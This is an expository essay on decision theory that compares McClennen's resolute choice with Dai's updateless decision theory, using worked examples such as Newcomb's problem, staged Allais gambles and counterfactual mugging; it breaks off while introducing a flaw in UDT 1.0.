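# Resolute choice and updateless decision theory: how far the two ideas agree

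## Plans, later choices, and when the two conflict

Resolute choice and updateless decision theory are proposals about how to choose rationally when an earlier plan conflicts with a present judgment. The philosopher Edward McClennen set out resolute choice in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. He held that an agent may rationally carry out the plan she judged best at the start, even if a fresh look at her options would favor something else. Wei Dai set out updateless decision theory in 2009 on LessWrong, an online discussion forum. An updateless agent follows the policy that is best overall, as judged from a standpoint before any of its observations. Both proposals give an earlier standpoint authority over a later one, which suggests that they may be the same idea. To judge whether they are, one has to know why plans and later choices sometimes conflict, though for a large class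 of agents and problems they never do.

### Three ways of choosing in a tree

Decision theorists draw a problem that unfolds over time as a decision tree. Lotito's literature review, *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, uses squares for the agent's choices and circles for chance events, with an outcome at the end of every path. A plan specifies what to do at every choice point the agent might reach. Writers on updateless theories usually call this a policy. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines a policy as a function from the history so far to the next action.

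In a small decision tree, Maya has an early train tomorrow, and friends have asked her to the pub. Before she leaves the house, she would most like to go for one drink and come home. Staying in is her second choice, and staying out until closing time is her last. But she knows that after one drink she will want to stay until closing time.

A naive chooser picks whatever looks best at each point without considering what she will want later. Naive Maya goes out intending to leave after one drink, changes her mind, and ends up with the outcome she ranked last. A sophisticated chooser works backward from her later choices. Sophisticated Maya sees that she would not carry out the one-drink plan, so she stays in, the better of her remaining options. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start and sticks to it. Resolute Maya goes out, has her drink and leaves, although by then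 she would rather stay out.

The tree has the same shape as Peter Hammond's 1976 example of a person wondering whether to try an addictive drug, which Lotito works through in the same three ways. Only the resolute chooser gets what she wanted at the outset, but this does not settle whether her choice is rational. Steele, in *Dynamic Decision Theory*, calls the sophisticated approach orthodox and describes resolute choice as treating both the past and the future as significant.

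### Expected utility and learning

Maya's evening involves no luck. When outcomes depend on chance, the standard way to rank options is by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. An outcome's utility is a number based on the agent's own preferences among gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, a traveler likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least. She is indifferent between a trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75.

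The usual rule for how an agent's probabilities should change as she learns is conditionalization. On learning E and nothing more, she replaces her probability for any claim X with P(X and E) / P(E), which was her old probability for X given E. For example, if she learns that a fair die landed on an even number, her probability for a six rises from 1/6 to 1/3. One argument for the rule goes back to P. M. Brown in 1976, and *What is conditionalization and why should we do it?* (2019) summarizes it. If an agent will face a decision after learning something, she expects, by her present probabilities, to do best by deciding with conditionalized ones. So in ordinary cases she trusts her better-informed future self.

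### Newcomb's problem

To compute an expected utility, the agent also needs the probability of each outcome *if* she takes a given action, and that "if" can be read in at least two ways. The readings give different probabilities in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick brought into philosophy in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. Earlier, a very reliable predictor forecast her choice, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it expected her to take that box alone.

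An evidential decision theorist treats her own act as evidence and conditions on it. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, and it is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so she takes one box. A causal decision theorist considers only what her act would cause. Nothing she does now can change the forecast, so she uses the same probability for a full box whichever act she is considering, and taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more. In Everitt and colleagues' notation, evidential theory weights each hidden state of the world *s* by P(*s* | *a*), its probability given the act, while causal theory uses P(*s*).

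A supposition rule specifies what else to vary when considering a candidate act or policy. The dispute over which rule is right arises even when the predictor is far from perfect. At these stakes, the evidential reasoner takes one box as soon as the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%. Evidential reasoning does not always look like the shrewder policy, however. Everitt and colleagues describe a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Stroking a kitten is evidence of infection, so the evidential reasoner avoids it, even though stroking the kitten does not cause infection.

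Newcomb's problem contains one choice, and the agent observes nothing that a plan could respond to, so a plan and a later choice cannot conflict. The problem matters for planning because a predictor can also link one branch of a decision tree to another.

### Why choosing branch by branch usually works

Take an agent who maximizes expected utility, whose utility function stays put, and who conditionalizes. She will observe exactly one of several events E and then act. The expected utility of her plan is

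EU(plan) = Σ P(E) × EU(plan | E)

with the sum running over the possible observations. This is just averaging in two stages. Now suppose that P(E) is the same whatever her plan, and that EU(plan | E) depends only on what the plan has her do at E. Each term in the sum then contains one choice that appears in no other term. To make the whole sum as large as possible, she can make each term as large as possible separately. And that is what she does anyway if she forgets about plans, waits to see E, and picks the best act then.

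For example, Maya takes either a red or a blue envelope after a fair coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the red envelope holds $8 and the blue one holds $5. If it lands tails, the red envelope holds $1 and the blue one holds $3. Her utility equals the number of dollars she receives.

| Plan | If heads | If tails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red after heads, red after tails | $8 | $1 | $4.50 |
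| Red after heads, blue after tails | $8 | $3 | $5.50 |
| Blue after heads, red after tails | $5 | $1 | $3.00 |
| Blue after heads, blue after tails | $5 | $3 | $4.00 |

The best plan is to take the red envelope after heads and the blue one after tails. Maya would make the same choices if she had no plan and just took the envelope with more money after seeing the coin. Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers all behave alike here, so there is no conflict between plan and later choice for McClennen's or Dai's theory to resolve.

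Statisticians have long known the general result. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, restate it for a decision maker who picks a rule before seeing data. If she maximizes expected utility on a single prior probability distribution, the act her best rule prescribes is still the best act once the data arrive. This may not hold for data to which she gave probability zero, because what the rule prescribes there doesn't affect its expected utility. Lim and Park also assume that she can combine rules, following one for some data and another for the rest. Without that assumption, the result can fail. If Maya had to name a single color for both results of the toss, she would name red, for $4.50, and after tails she would wish she could switch.

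### How it fails

An agent who does not rank gambles by expected utility usually violates the independence axiom, which says that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. Many people violate it in a pattern named after the economist Maurice Allais. Let A be $1 million for certain, and let B be a 10/11 chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing. A person has an 11% chance of getting to choose between A and B. If the choice never comes up, she receives $1 million in the first version and nothing in the second. Comparing whole gambles in advance, most people prefer the plan to choose A in the first version and the plan to choose B in the second. But once the choice has come up, the possible outcomes are the same in both versions. As Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1968, someone who considers only those outcomes will choose the same way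 in both versions, and so will break one of her two plans.

Agents who guard against the worst case run into similar trouble. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) describes an agent who must guess whether a quantity Y is 0 or 1. She knows that Y = 1 has probability 2/3. She will see a signal before guessing, but does not know how it relates to Y. In advance, her safest rule is to guess 1 whatever she sees, which is wrong a third of the time. But after either signal, every probability for Y is compatible with what she knows, so her safest course is to guess at random, which is wrong half the time. She can foresee this switch in advance. The two-stage sum does not help her, because the distribution that is worst for a plan as a whole need not be the worst after each signal.

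Changing tastes are a simpler case. The later self values the outcomes differently than it did when the plan was made, as Maya does at the pub. This can also happen without alcohol. An agent that always counts payoffs over the same number of steps ahead can change its mind as that window moves forward, as Everitt and colleagues note, whereas an agent with a fixed final date does not.

In the remaining kind of failure, the agent's tastes and her way of ranking gambles stay the same, but her choice after one observation may affect the probability or the payoff of another branch. We can add an infallible predictor to the envelope example to show this. Before the toss, it forecasts what Maya would do after tails, and if it forecasts that she would take red, it adds $6 to both of the heads envelopes. Taking red after either result now averages ($14 + $1) / 2 = $7.50, while taking red after heads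 and blue after tails still averages $5.50. But if the coin lands tails, she can't get the extra money, and red holds $1 while blue holds $3. The best plan therefore has her take the worse envelope after tails, even though her preferences are steady and she has conditionalized correctly. This happens because the heads term of the sum now depends on what the plan has her do after tails.

McClennen worked on agents whose tastes change, but mainly on agents who depart from expected utility. In *Connections*, a chapter of the 1990 book, he describes resolute choice as the solution to a "very specific problem", that of agents whose evaluations do not fit the expected utility approach. Lotito readily extends the idea to changed tastes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more doubtful, and holds that the conditions for resolute choice are missing in the case of Ulysses, because the sirens'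 song changes his preferences for no reason he could endorse. Updateless theory addresses the link between branches, and its best-known case, counterfactual mugging, has the same structure as the envelopes with a predictor. So the two theories start from different problems. An agent can satisfy every axiom of expected utility and still face the conflict that concerned Dai. Removing the predictor would end that agent's conflict but would not help an agent with Allais's preferences.

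### What "dynamic consistency" means

Writers on all of these problems use "dynamic consistency", but in different senses. Lotito uses it to mean that the agent does what she planned to do, barring new information or a slip. Naive Maya fails this test, but sophisticated Maya passes because she planned to stay in and did so. Resolute Maya also passes. Lotito distinguishes this sense from a much weaker one in Hammond's 1982 work, under which nobody could be inconsistent because any series of moves carries out some plan.

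Lim and Park consider a pair of criteria, one for use before the data and one for use after. They call the pair consistent if whatever is best by the earlier criterion is still best by the later one. Maya's two rankings of her evening fail that test however she behaves. Grünwald and Halpern distinguish two conditions. They call a problem time consistent if the same decision rules are optimal before and after the observation. They reserve "dynamic consistency" for a condition on the whole ranking: a rule that does at least as well as another after every possible observation must also do at least as well beforehand. Their worst-case guesser fails both conditions.

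Another sense matters when predictors are involved. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* (causal decision theory), Schwarz considers whether an agent who could rationally choose a plan as a whole could also rationally carry it out one act at a time. His counterexample to this claim is a variant of Newcomb's problem. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor foresaw one-boxing. The agent may also let a coin decide, and the predictor cannot foresee how it will land. She then bets on whether the prediction was accurate. A bet that it was accurate wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was mistaken wins $75 or loses $25.

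Schwarz's causal reasoner accepts only choices that still look best once she expects to make them. If she has to choose a whole plan at once, she cannot settle on taking one box and betting on accuracy, which would earn her $125. If she expected to do that, she would be sure of the $100 and would expect $175 from taking both boxes and betting on a mistake. The only plan that passes her test is to toss the coin and bet on a mistake, which averages $75. If she makes the two choices separately, however, she can take one box, bet on accuracy, and leave with $125. The counterexample applies to a version of causal decision theory on which she must pick the best of the choices that pass the test, but not to a more permissive version. It is still a reason not to assume that control over whole plans is always worth having.

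From here on, "dynamic consistency" has Lotito's meaning of carrying out one's adopted plan at every later point. Sophisticated and resolute choosers both do this, so requiring it cannot by itself settle whether Maya should stay in or go out for one drink. McClennen needed a further argument for going out.

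## Resolute choice as McClennen defended it

McClennen's argument for going out comes from a dispute over the foundations of expected utility. In the late 1980s, Peter Hammond argued that anyone who judges acts purely by their consequences, and does so throughout a decision tree, must obey the expected utility axioms. McClennen split Hammond's principle into several conditions in *Rationality conditions on dynamic choice* (1990), the seventh chapter of his book. Together, these conditions imply the independence axiom and the axiom that an agent's preferences form a coherent ranking. An agent with Allais's preferences must therefore break at least one of the conditions. McClennen claimed that she can break one of them, separability, and be no worse off for it.

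### Conditions on choice in a tree

Lotito states the conditions both in words and formally. Simple reduction applies to trees in which the agent makes a single choice at the outset and chance determines everything after that. She should rank the plans in such a tree exactly as she ranks their prospects. A plan's prospect is the probability distribution over final outcomes from carrying it out.

Most plans take more than one choice to carry out. Suppose a machine could execute any plan in the tree once the agent pressed a button at the start. McClennen's next condition requires her to accept the same plans with or without the machine. He calls this condition normal-form/extensive-form coincidence, shortened here to "agreement". Agreement and simple reduction together mean that a plan is worth what its prospect is worth, however many steps it takes.

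The other two conditions concern choices partway through a tree. At any such point there are three sets of options to compare:

- the planned set, which contains the continuations of the plans she accepted at the start;
- the current set, which contains the continuations she accepts now that she has arrived;
- the fresh set, which contains what she would accept if the rest of the tree were a new problem with no history.

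Dynamic consistency requires the planned and current sets to match, and separability requires the current and fresh sets to match, so an agent who satisfies both must have the same planned and fresh sets. If an agent violates independence, these two sets sometimes differ. In the ninth chapter, *Reinterpreting dynamic consistency* (1990), McClennen states the general result that for any agent whose ranking of gambles violates independence, there is some tree in which she will break dynamic consistency if she satisfies all the other conditions.

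A naive chooser follows the fresh set when she arrives, so she gives up dynamic consistency. A resolute chooser follows the planned set and gives up separability. A sophisticated chooser works out the fresh set in advance and rejects any plan that conflicts with it, which makes all three sets match. But she thereby rejects a plan she would have chosen if the machine could carry it out for her, so she gives up agreement.

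Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, defines dynamic consistency differently from McClennen. She compares what an agent does in a decision tree with what the agent would do if everything had to be settled at the start, and counts the agent as consistent only if the two match. The sophisticated chooser is therefore dynamically inconsistent by her definition but not by McClennen's, though they agree on what that chooser does.

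### An Allais problem in stages

To see the conditions come apart, it helps to have an agent with a definite rule for ranking gambles. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, defends a rule called risk-weighted expected utility, and uses an agent named Rhoda to illustrate it. For a gamble with three outcomes, whose utilities from worst to best are u₁, u₂ and u₃, the rule is

REU = u₁ + r(P₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃) × (u₃ − u₂)

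P₂ is the probability of getting at least the middle outcome, and P₃ is the probability of getting the best one. The agent starts from the worst case and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of its probability. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Rhoda has r(p) = p², so a one-half chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of its value, and she gives bad outcomes more weight than expected utility would.

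Let her utilities be 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million. In the first version of the Allais problem, she has an 11% chance of choosing between a sure $1 million and the gamble, which gives her a 10/11 chance of $5 million. If the choice never comes up, she gets $1 million.

Judged in advance, the safe plan scores 1 because it guarantees her $1 million. The risky plan gives her a 0.01 chance of nothing, a 0.89 chance of $1 million and a 0.10 chance of $5 million. It scores 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901, slightly less than the safe plan. But if the choice comes up and she considers only what can still happen, the gamble scores (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, far more than the sure million, which scores 1.

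Rhoda has learned nothing about the gamble in the meantime, and her tastes are the same. Viewed in advance, the gamble reduces her chance of at least $1 million from 100% to 99%. That lowers the plan's value to her by 0.0199, while the 10% chance of getting $5 million instead adds only 0.01. At the choice point the risk of nothing is larger, at 1/11, but so is the chance of $5 million. An expected utility maximizer with the same utilities would favor gambling both times, since she would score the risky plan at 1.09 and the gamble at about 1.82.

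| Rhoda | Plan at the start | Act if the choice comes up | Condition she gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Take the sure million | Gamble | Dynamic consistency |
| Sophisticated | Gamble | Gamble | Agreement |
| Resolute | Take the sure million | Take the sure million | Separability |

Naive and sophisticated Rhoda act alike, because this tree has no early exit like Maya's option to stay at home. The only difference is that sophisticated Rhoda foresees the gamble. Judged in advance, both get a prospect worth 0.9901, and only resolute Rhoda gets the one worth 1.

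Whether Rhoda can simply trust her later judgment also depends on the prize in the other branch, even though she can no longer win it by the time she chooses. In the second version, where that branch pays her nothing, the plan to gamble scores 0.10² × 2 = 0.02 in advance, and the plan to take the million scores 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121. She therefore plans to gamble, and she still wants to when the time comes.

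### Machina and the risk already borne

The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that such a prize should still count. In his view, an agent who does not maximize expected utility has no reason to treat the choice point as a new problem. She has borne the risk of a different outcome, and that risk can still affect the value of what remains. Machina rejects what he calls consequentialism, which is in effect McClennen's separability.

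In Lotito's account, Machina's agent keeps the whole original distribution in her calculation, including the branches that chance has ruled out. At the choice point, Rhoda would then compare the sure million with the gamble, each combined with the 0.89 chance of a million that she might have received. The sure million scores 1 and the gamble 0.9901, as they did at the start, so she prefers the million and takes it.

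Etchart-Vincent retells Machina's best-known example, in which a mother has one gift and two children. Mom does not mind whether Abigail or Benjamin gets the gift, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either of them outright. This ranking violates independence, under which a mixture of two equally good options is as good as each of them. Abigail wins the toss, and Benjamin asks for another. Mom refuses, telling him that he has had his chance. If she considered only what could still happen, she would have to agree to a second toss, since she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the gift outright.

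Mom's answer is hard to fault, but an expected utility theorist can accept it. He can treat "Abigail gets the gift after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the gift because Mom said so" as different outcomes, which makes Mom an ordinary maximizer who values fairness. The same move is less convincing for Rhoda. Buchak objects that if a theorist may divide outcomes as finely as he likes and give them any utilities, he can attribute almost any utility function to an agent. So Mom's case illustrates Machina's idea but doesn't show that rational agents may break the axioms.

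Lotito treats Machina's agent and McClennen's resolute chooser as the same kind of agent, and Machina himself listed resolute choice among the antecedents of his approach. The two agents make the same choices in the staged Allais problem, but Etchart-Vincent points out that Machina's agent needs no resolve, because her preferences at the choice point already favor the plan. Machina's method also doesn't help Maya at the pub. Nothing in her evening depends on chance, so she has borne no risk that could count against the second drink.

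### The pragmatic argument

To decide between sophisticated and resolute choice, McClennen borrowed a kind of argument from the defenders of expected utility. In the fifth chapter of his book, *Pragmatic arguments* (1990), he describes arguments that an agent who rejects an axiom will sometimes serve her own interests less well than she could have. The usual example is a money pump, a series of trades that is certain to leave an agent poorer. McClennen accepted this standard and used it to argue against separability. Lotito reports in *Resolute Choice in interaction* that McClennen followed Hume in asking only that an agent choose means sufficient to her ends. On this view, rationality requires a principle only if breaking it leads her to pursue her aims less effectively than she could have in the same circumstances.

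Naive choice fails by that standard. McClennen's example uses gambles from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. An agent prefers $2,400 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Many people share these preferences, which violate independence. She must first pick one of two branches. The upper branch gives her a 34% chance to choose between the certain $2,400 and the 33/34 chance of $2,500, and nothing otherwise. The lower branch gives her a 34% chance of $2,401, and $1 otherwise.

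Going up and then trying for the $2,500 gives her a 33% chance of $2,500, the prospect she likes best. The naive chooser goes up with that plan, but if she gets to choose, she takes the $2,400 instead. She ends up with $2,400 or nothing, when the lower branch would have paid a dollar more in either case. The sophisticated chooser foresees this and takes the lower branch. The resolute chooser goes up, carries out her plan, and gets her favorite prospect.

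The sophisticated chooser does better than the naive one here, but she will pay other people to do what she could do herself. McClennen describes this weakness at the opening of the twelfth chapter, *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990). Suppose that someone offers, before the draw, to hold Rhoda to the safe plan for a fee that lowers her utility by 0.005. Sophisticated Rhoda expects to gamble if nobody stops her, which is worth 0.9901 to her now. Paying the fee guarantees her 0.995, so she accepts. She would accept any fee below 0.0099. Resolute Rhoda gets the same million in every case without paying a fee, because she takes it when the time comes.

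McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, extends the complaint to binding devices in general, which use up resources, reduce flexibility and freedom, and usually secure only part of what the agent wanted. He traces these drawbacks to the way a sophisticated chooser predicts what her future self will do and adjusts to it, much as she would adjust to a stranger. He denies that this is coordination in any meaningful sense. An agent who could coordinate with her future self would not need a binding device.

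If that is right, an agent loses nothing by violating separability and sometimes avoids a fee she would otherwise pay. By the Humean standard, rationality then does not require separability, or the independence axiom insofar as the case for it rests on separability. McClennen (1990) concluded that the theory of rational choice is less deterministic than many suppose.

This accounting leaves out the effort of deliberation. An agent who respects separability can work backward through a tree and settle each choice by itself. A resolute chooser has to compare whole plans, and Etchart-Vincent notes that there may be a tremendous number of them. If ten different chance results each lead to a choice between two acts, the separable chooser makes ten comparisons, while the resolute chooser has 1,024 plans to rank, although shortcuts exist for some rankings.

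### Whether the later self gains

A more serious objection, which McClennen himself states in *The feasibility of resolute choice*, is that the resolute plan was never feasible. On this view, agents can make resolutions, but when the time comes to act, they will choose as they would if the problem were new. Somebody who sets out to be resolute will therefore behave like a naive chooser. If so, sophisticated Rhoda does not waste her fee, because it buys the best outcome she can get.

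McClennen concedes part of this. He writes in the 1993 article that Ulysses can stand for either of two predicaments. The Sirens' song may overwhelm Ulysses's will, as a physically addictive drug might, and in that case he should have himself tied to the mast. Or he may be disposed to reconsider his plan at each new moment, even though he has learned nothing new. McClennen's argument concerns only the second case, which narrows his disagreement with the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy over Ulysses.

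For agents who merely reconsider, McClennen proposes a test that Lotito calls intrapersonal optimality. One can expect an agent to be resolute if both her earlier and her later self do better by being resolute than they would otherwise. Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* illustrates the idea with Irene, who wants to diet next week but expects to give in. She could instead have her dentist wire her jaw shut.

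| | Stick to the diet | Wire the jaw | Abandon the diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irene now | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Irene next week | 3 | 1 | 5 |

If Irene expects to give in, she will have her jaw wired, which gives her present self a payoff of 4 and next week's self a payoff of 1. Sticking to the diet without the wire is better for both selves, with payoffs of 5 and 3. So next week's Irene also benefits from being someone who sticks to her diet. The same holds for Rhoda if she would otherwise pay to be bound, because at the choice point a million is better than a million minus the fee.

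But next week, when Irene is hungry and her jaw is free, the dentist is no longer a threat, and she can abandon the diet and get 5 instead of 3. Her later self benefited from the earlier Irene's expectation that she would hold out, and breaking the diet now cannot undo that benefit. The earlier Irene has the same role as the predictor in the envelope example, since she treats her later self according to a forecast of what that self will do. The payoffs show why it is good to be resolute, but they give next week's Irene no reason to refuse the cake if she looks only at what can still happen. McClennen can reply that looking only at what can still happen is separability, the principle in dispute. That is fair, but it means that he cannot persuade anyone who already accepts separability by pointing to the gains to both selves.

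The gains also depend on what the agent would do if she were not resolute. If nobody offers to bind Rhoda, her later self would get to gamble, which is worth 1.65 by her fresh ranking, whereas resoluteness leaves her with 1. In the example from Kahneman and Tversky, a resolute later self faces a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but under the sophisticated plan the same luck would have brought her $2,401 for certain, which she prefers by her fresh ranking. In both cases resoluteness makes the earlier self better off and the later self worse off. Maya's two selves both prefer the resolute evening to staying in, provided that even at the pub she would rather have had one drink than none. So McClennen's argument is strongest when the alternative is a precaution that gives up a lot, and it does not cover every case in which a resolute chooser would stick to her plan. Lotito accordingly calls intrapersonal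 optimality at least a partial solution to the problem of feasibility.

A private rule may also keep the later self to the plan. Etchart-Vincent draws on the psychiatrist George Ainslie's idea that people keep such rules, which work only as long as they never break them. A lapse today sets a precedent for tomorrow, so giving in does more harm than the single occasion suggests. This gives the later self a reason she can recognize even if she looks only forward, but only where similar temptations will recur, and Rhoda faces just one draw. In the few experiments that Etchart-Vincent could cite in 2002, subjects mostly respected separability and broke their plans, which was discouraging for McClennen. This is some evidence that resoluteness is hard, but it cannot show that people are incapable of it or that they would be wrong to try.

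Buchak traces the disagreement to two pictures of what an agent is. Sophisticated choice fits the first, in which an agent is a series of momentary selves. Each self can influence the next only as she might influence another person, and none ever has a whole plan as an option. In the second picture, the agent is the person who lasts through the whole decision tree. She can choose among plans, and it would be odd for her to treat her own later acts as fixed facts. Buchak does not decide between the pictures, but she thinks it is a mistake to combine sophisticated choice with the complaint that the agent passed up a better plan, because on the first picture nobody could have chosen that plan.

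### What resoluteness consists in

Suppose Maya has her one drink and goes home. We could describe this in several ways, and writers have meant different things by "resolute choice".

She may have been unable to stay, because she had already decided. *Rational self-commitment* presents an argument of this kind by Scott Shapiro about a modern Ulysses, who can go home or enter a bar. Shapiro holds that if he has genuinely decided to go home, the decision has removed the option of entering the bar, so he has nothing left to choose. Resoluteness then binds him as a rope would, but it is internal and uses no resources. This reading makes McClennen's theory easier to accept but also less radical. A sophisticated chooser plans around whatever she will be able and willing to do, so if her own decision can close off an option, she can include that in her plan. She also doesn't have to violate separability,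 because she no longer has a choice to make at that point. The remaining dispute is about whether human psychology gives decisions this power.

Or Maya may have wanted to leave because she had planned to. McClennen endorsed this reading before the book appeared. In *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, McClennen (1988) insists that a rational agent never acts against the preferences for actions that she has at the time of choice. This is consistent with the usual description of a resolute chooser as someone who carries out a choice she disprefers, if she would disprefer the act as a fresh problem but prefers it as part of her plan. On this reading, Maya would have chosen another drink if she had wandered into the pub by chance. McClennen knew that psychologists had found many cases in which preferences shift with context in ways that seem irrational, but he suggested that such shifts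 are useful in some situations, and hence rational.

Maya's preference for following the plan has to come from seeing what the plan achieves, not from a taste for consistency. In *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a chapter of her book, Piper reports that McClennen dismissed taste as the explanation, and she agrees, since some people have such a taste and others lack it. This raises a difficulty for the bargain between selves. If Maya's later preferences already follow the plan, there is no reluctant later self to persuade. If they don't yet follow it, the gains have to change them, but without a binding device, Rhoda's later self had nothing to gain.

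On a further reading, Maya wanted to stay and left anyway. David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that it can be rational to be disposed to cooperate, and to act on that disposition even when another act would bring more utility, because people with the disposition get better opportunities. He called such a person a constrained maximizer. McClennen thought the name misleading for his own agent, who chooses the available act she most prefers, without any constraint. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, uses "resoluteness" in a sense closer to Gauthier's, for sticking to a plan that conflicts with one's present preferences. She examines arguments that it can be rational not to reconsider, and that an agent may follow a beneficial way of deliberating even where it leads her to act against her preferences. Defenders of this reading must explain why the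 benefits of a disposition justify each act that comes from it, while defenders of the second reading must explain why a plan should change what an agent prefers.

The readings differ over whether the agent needs to have made a plan, which matters for a comparison with updateless theory. In the envelope problem with a predictor, suppose that Maya hears about the predictor only after the coin has landed tails. The best policy, judged from before the toss, still has her take the red envelope with $1 rather than the blue one with $3. But she never adopted a plan, so resoluteness does not apply to her if it is an internal commitment or a preference that responds to an adopted plan. Gauthier's version might still apply, if she already has a general disposition to act on the policy she would have wanted. In a note that Piper quotes in the same chapter, McClennen allows that an agent might treat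 as relevant what she *would* have resolved to do, had she considered the matter earlier.

Machina's version does not lead Maya to the red envelope, although it looks closer to updatelessness than any of these because it does not require a plan. Machina's agent considers what she might have received on the other branch, but treats that amount as fixed while she compares her options. Maya maximizes expected utility, so adding the same amount to both options leaves blue ahead by $2. She has a reason to take red only if she treats the contents of the heads envelopes as depending on what she does after tails.

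## Updateless decision theory and the choice of policies

Updateless theorists do treat the other branch in that way, even when the agent knows it did not happen. Their standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in the LessWrong post *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009).

### A coin that has already landed

Omega, an honest and infallible predictor, tells Maya that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, provided it had predicted that she would pay after tails. Maya will never meet Omega again, and she had no chance to commit to paying because she first heard of the game after the toss.

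Her possible policies are to pay if asked and to refuse if asked. Judged from before the toss, with utility equal to dollars, their values are

EU(pay) = ½ × $10,000 + ½ × (−$100) = $4,950

EU(refuse) = ½ × $0 + ½ × $0 = $0

But the coin has landed tails, so paying now costs Maya $100 and brings her nothing.

Choosing branch by branch fails here because the value of the heads branch depends entirely on what Maya would do after tails. She makes no choice after heads, and nothing she does affects the coin's probabilities. If she treats the heads payoff as a fixed amount *h*, paying is worth ½*h* − $50 and refusing is worth ½*h*, so refusing looks better by $50 whatever *h* is. If she instead lets *h* vary with her policy, paying is better by $4,950.

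Paying is the better policy even if Omega is fallible, as long as paying raises the probability of getting the $10,000 after heads by more than one percentage point. The threshold is one point because 1% of $10,000 is $100, the amount she would lose after tails.

Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about Newcomb's problem, but on the usual reading both refuse to pay Omega. An evidential reasoner accepts that her paying would be strong evidence that Omega predicted it. But she has already conditionalized on tails, and after tails the prediction makes no difference to what she receives. Changing her supposition rule is therefore not enough to make her pay. She also has to compare her options without first conditionalizing on how the coin landed.

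A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a rival predictor, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose Maya initially assigns probability *p* to meeting No-mega and 1 − *p* to meeting Omega. Paying Omega is then worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and refusing is worth *p* × $10,000, so paying is the better policy only if *p* is below about 0.33. An updateless agent who has met Omega still gives No-mega its original weight. Other commenters replied that one can just as easily imagine a predictor that does the opposite, so these remote possibilities should roughly cancel out. The case for paying depends on this claim about the prior, which may be right.

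### The agent as an algorithm

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S. S has access to its own source code and an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and it has to return an output Y. To choose well, it has to work out what would follow if S returned one output on X instead of another.

Some of the consequences are direct, since any program that runs S on X receives Y. Others are logical, since if a different program always returns the same output as S, the output of S also determines what that program returns, even if neither runs the other. An accurate predictor's model of the agent is a program of this kind. Dai treats the physical universe as a program too, with S running somewhere inside it.

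The agent is usually unsure which program its universe is. Dai therefore gives it a list of candidate world-programs and a utility function over their complete histories. In the simplest case, this amounts to a fixed weight for each program and a fixed utility for each way the program might run. The weights play the part of a prior probability distribution, and S does not change them when it receives an input. It returns the output Y that maximizes

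Σ P_Y(E) × U(E)

Here E ranges over the possible combined histories of the world-programs, U(E) is the utility of E, and P_Y(E) is the probability of E supposing that S returns Y on X.

Dai models counterfactual mugging with an agent that starts with $100. (He has Omega ask after heads, but the example is easier to follow with Nesov's labels.) In the tails program, Omega asks S for the money and subtracts $100 if S pays. In the heads program, Omega adds $10,000 if it predicts that S would pay if asked. If S pays when asked, the agent ends up with $0 in the tails program and $10,100 in the heads program, for an average of $5,050. If S refuses, it ends up with $100 in both. Paying therefore yields $4,950 more on average, which matches Nesov's figure.

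When S receives the input "tails", it does not discard the heads program, because the prediction in that program depends on S's output for "tails". S can ignore any program that neither runs S on this input nor otherwise depends on that output, because such a program adds the same amount to the value of every option. The algorithm therefore needs no separate step to set some probabilities to zero and scale up the others.

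Dai left much unfinished. He assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that somehow supplies the probabilities P_Y, and he did not know how to translate human preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. He also called expected utility a placeholder for a better way of handling uncertainty about mathematics. In principle, one could rank policies by a rule like Rhoda's instead.

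### Choosing the whole policy at once

This first version, now called UDT 1.0, chooses an output for one input at a time. Dai had assumed that this would give an agent the best overall policy, but in 2010 he found a case in which it apparently would not.

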